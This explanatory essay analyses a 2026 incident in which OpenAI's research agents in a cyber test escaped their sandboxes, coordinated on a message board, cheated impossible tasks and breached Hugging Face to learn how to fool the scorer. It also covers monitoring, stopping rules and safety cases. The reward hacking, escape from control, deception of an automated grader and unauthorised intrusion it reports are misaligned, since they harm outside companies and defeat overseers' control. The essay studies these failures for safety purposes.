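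OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and had blocked the test entirely by the next day. By 25 July it thought it had halted all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, but on 29 July staff found another version from the same family and shut it down too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers, for two weeks on models it planned to release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold.

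The two reports support some parts of this account better than others. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, but OpenAI alone set the dates and could redact non-public information. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also admit they kept in mind that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed warnings is OpenAI's own. That account is believable because it embarrasses OpenAI, though OpenAI may have left things out.

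### The analysis that the story gives

Someone who reasons from *Frankenstein* would say that a creation escaped, that its maker lacked foresight, and that someone must be held responsible, and each of these claims is at least partly right.

The agents got out of the place where OpenAI had put them and did harm where nobody at OpenAI was watching. But they were working from inside OpenAI's research systems, so the company could stop them by ending the test once it knew what they were doing. The word "escape" wrongly suggests a creature loose in the forest that its maker would have to hunt down. Shelley's creature is also alone and begs for a companion, whereas the agents achieved things together that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

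The charge about foresight is the least accurate. OpenAI had foreseen that a model good at breaking into computers might try to get out, so it built sandboxes. But it failed to act on what its own staff had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents this as the main finding of the technical report. Victor knows everything about the creature and tells nobody, but a company can fail to act on what its staff know without anyone keeping a secret. At OpenAI, one team had seen the message board in May and other staff had traced an alarm to it in June, yet the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not grasp its importance in early July.

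Someone must answer for the attack, but saying so does not identify who. The candidates include the staff who let the run continue in June, whoever decided to resume testing on 7 July, and the people who designed the rewards used in training. They made different mistakes, and correcting one would leave the others in place.

### Revenge and a test score

The story misleads most about motive. The creature kills people Victor loves in order to make him suffer. METR found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored.

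Some of the tasks were impossible, because the weakness the agent was supposed to use could not do what the task required. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for a way to cheat, and within hours of starting the message board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag and would fail any agent that had cheated. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check they were worried about.

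The agents had no interest in hurting Hugging Face, and the next company at risk would be any other that might hold information about their test. A person who expected revenge would instead have protected OpenAI's staff and friends, as somebody should have protected Elizabeth in the novel. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent of the test, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The remedy is therefore different from kindness, since removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the agents' reason to cheat.

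OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, as an attempt to steal solutions. METR thinks this motive mattered less, since many agents were already confident their tasks had no solution. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

An innocent creature is also a poor analogy for these agents. In transcripts that METR read, agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, then joined because they expected it to help the others. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) earlier suggestion, made in July, that the models might not even have thought of their work as cheating. It does not contradict the Hugging Face employee quoted in the same article, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, as opposed to the automated scorer. Both findings rely on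 the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked, which may be an incomplete guide to why a model acts as it does.

OpenAI traced the habit to training. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the research model. Unlike the creature, who learns violence from people who mistreat him, the model learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating.

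### The same event, line by line

A specific safety analysis states which system could cause which harm and how, gives the evidence, and names a safeguard, a test and a responsible person. The version below adds a rule for when to stop, because the decision not to stop did so much damage in this example.

| Line | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| System | An unreleased research model and, to a small extent, GPT-5.6 Sol, running as tens of thousands of agents in a cyber test without the usual product safeguards |
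| Harm | Unauthorised control of parts of another company's systems, stolen credentials and copied private code |
| Pathway | Training rewards some cheating; agents meet impossible tasks; a shared service lets them contact one another and reach the internet; they find exposed credentials and use them against Hugging Face |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board, both examined by METR; OpenAI's own records |
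| Safeguard that failed | Isolation, because the sandboxes depended on a shared service; then escalation, because staff who saw the warnings let testing continue |
| Test that would have shown it | Before the run, have equally capable agents try to get out or contact one another; look for tasks that no model has ever solved |
| Rule for stopping | In June, the judgment of the staff on call; since August, a pause unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false |
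| Responsible person | Unclear; OpenAI promised in its report to settle who decides on pausing and ending such activity |

The last two lines matter most. The alarm of 27 June worked, and the staff who responded identified the cause correctly two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A better alarm would not have helped unless someone had then stopped the test. The 30-minute rule is an improvement because it makes pausing the normal response to doubt, but it still depends on what counts as a false alarm. The staff in June did not think the alarm was false, but they apparently did not find its cause serious, and someone could reason the same way under the new rule.

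Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the people who built the system already knew what the agents had done. The result also means little without the number of false alarms, since a monitor that flagged everything would have passed too.

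A real test followed on 20 September, when a model in training got onto the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network settings. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Detection and response were much faster than in July, but the sandbox had failed again.

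### What a safety case adds

The table explains one chain of events after it has happened. It is harder to argue in advance that an activity is safe enough, which is what a safety case must do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop or release.

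A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "these agents can take this test without harming anyone outside the company". The writer divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In this case, the smaller claims might be that the sandbox will contain the agents, that a monitor will detect any escape, and that someone will then stop the run in time. Suppose, for illustration, that each protection fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if whatever defeats the sandbox always disables the monitor too, the figure is one in 100. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that the protections are independent. In July, one shared service gave the agents both a way to communicate with one another and a way out of the sandbox.

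A safety case also requires the developer to show that a project is safe, whereas normally its critics have to show that it is dangerous. If the developer's argument fails, the project is put on hold.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any reinforcement learning run on the company's most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities in AI models are harder to foresee than faults in an aircraft. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the guidelines under three headings. Developers should avoid rewarding cheating, contain the model, and monitor what it does. They should also keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.

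The proposal also addresses who is responsible, which the technical report left unclear. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and both would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alarm in time, the run would pause automatically.

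However, all these reviewers work for OpenAI, and a manager who vetoes a run delays the company's product. This is why proposals for outside evaluators and audits matter. The guidelines also cover only training, not the use of models inside or outside the company. They would have applied to the training in which the research model learned to cheat, but perhaps not to the test in which it broke out.

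OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems, which is close to the test in the table. But it says only that its internal safety group and a board committee "may" review its decisions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted whether the September proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI carried out all of it.

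A safety case can miss a danger if its list of pathways is incomplete. In April, hardly anyone would have thought to list agents leaving one another notes in a software store. By June, someone writing a safety case could have included this pathway, but only if the team that saw the notes in May had told them about it.

### Turning a Frankenstein claim into questions

Readers who meet the comparison in a speech or a column can work towards the same eight lines.

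1. Replace the characters with names. Which system is the creature, and which company or person is Victor?
2. Replace dramatic verbs such as "escape" and "turn on" with an action and the people it would harm.
3. Write out the steps that lead from the system to the harm. For each one, ask whether anyone has observed it, and what would count as evidence against it.
4. Ask which safeguard should interrupt those steps, who last tested it, and what they found.
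5. Ask what result would stop the project, who has the power to stop it, and who answers for a failure to do so.
6. Keep a note of anything in the claim that none of these questions covers.

A columnist might write, "Like Frankenstein, Silicon Valley has built a monster it cannot control, and sooner or later it will turn on us." "Silicon Valley" is too broad to investigate, but OpenAI in July 2026 is specific enough. The monster is then OpenAI's research model.

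"Cannot control" contains three claims: that OpenAI could not contain the agents, could not detect their escape and could not stop them. The columnist is right about the first, since the agents reached the internet on 8 July, and has a good case on the second, since OpenAI did not notice for 11 days. The third is wrong, at least for this model, because staff began to shut down the test within six hours of the alarm on 19 July.

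The transcripts give no support for the hostility that "turn on us" predicts. The evidence fits a different prediction, that agents with a task they cannot solve will sometimes break into other people's computers to get a better score. This prediction can be tested, and after the incident OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product cut the rate to less than 1 per cent of what it had been. A reader could ask what the rate is for the newest model, whether it holds without those instructions, and whether anyone outside OpenAI has repeated the experiment.

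The columnist could then write, "In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, two weeks after OpenAI staff had seen a warning and let the test continue. Who at OpenAI can stop the next test, and who outside the company has checked?" This is less exciting than the original, but OpenAI could answer these questions, and others could check the answers.

### What the procedure loses

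The sixth step is needed because the other five leave out part of what the columnist meant. "Silicon Valley has built a monster" suggests that nobody should have built it, but every line of the safety analysis is about how to carry out the project safely, not whether to do it at all. OpenAI could fill in all eight lines perfectly for its next cyber test without giving any reason why a private company should train models that can break into other companies' systems. Its reason for testing them, to find out what safeguards they need, applies only once the models exist.

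The procedure also puts fears that nobody can yet spell out at a disadvantage. A critic who had said in April that the agents would find some way around their sandboxes, without knowing how, would have been right but would have failed at the third step. An empty line in the analysis may mean that there is no danger, or that nobody has found the pathway yet. The analysis also has no line for harm to the system itself, so it would leave out a duty like the one Victor owes the creature.

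OpenAI's own leaders have raised a question of this larger kind. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, describes a proposal by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a system that shares its developers' aims if they could no longer understand what it could do.

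The procedure applies easily to part of the proposal. Altman and Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set threshold of ability. They would base the threshold partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At present nobody outside OpenAI checks the figures, because they come from its internal code. But OpenAI believes society should decide how far machines should be allowed to surpass people, and no measurement of a model can settle that question. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
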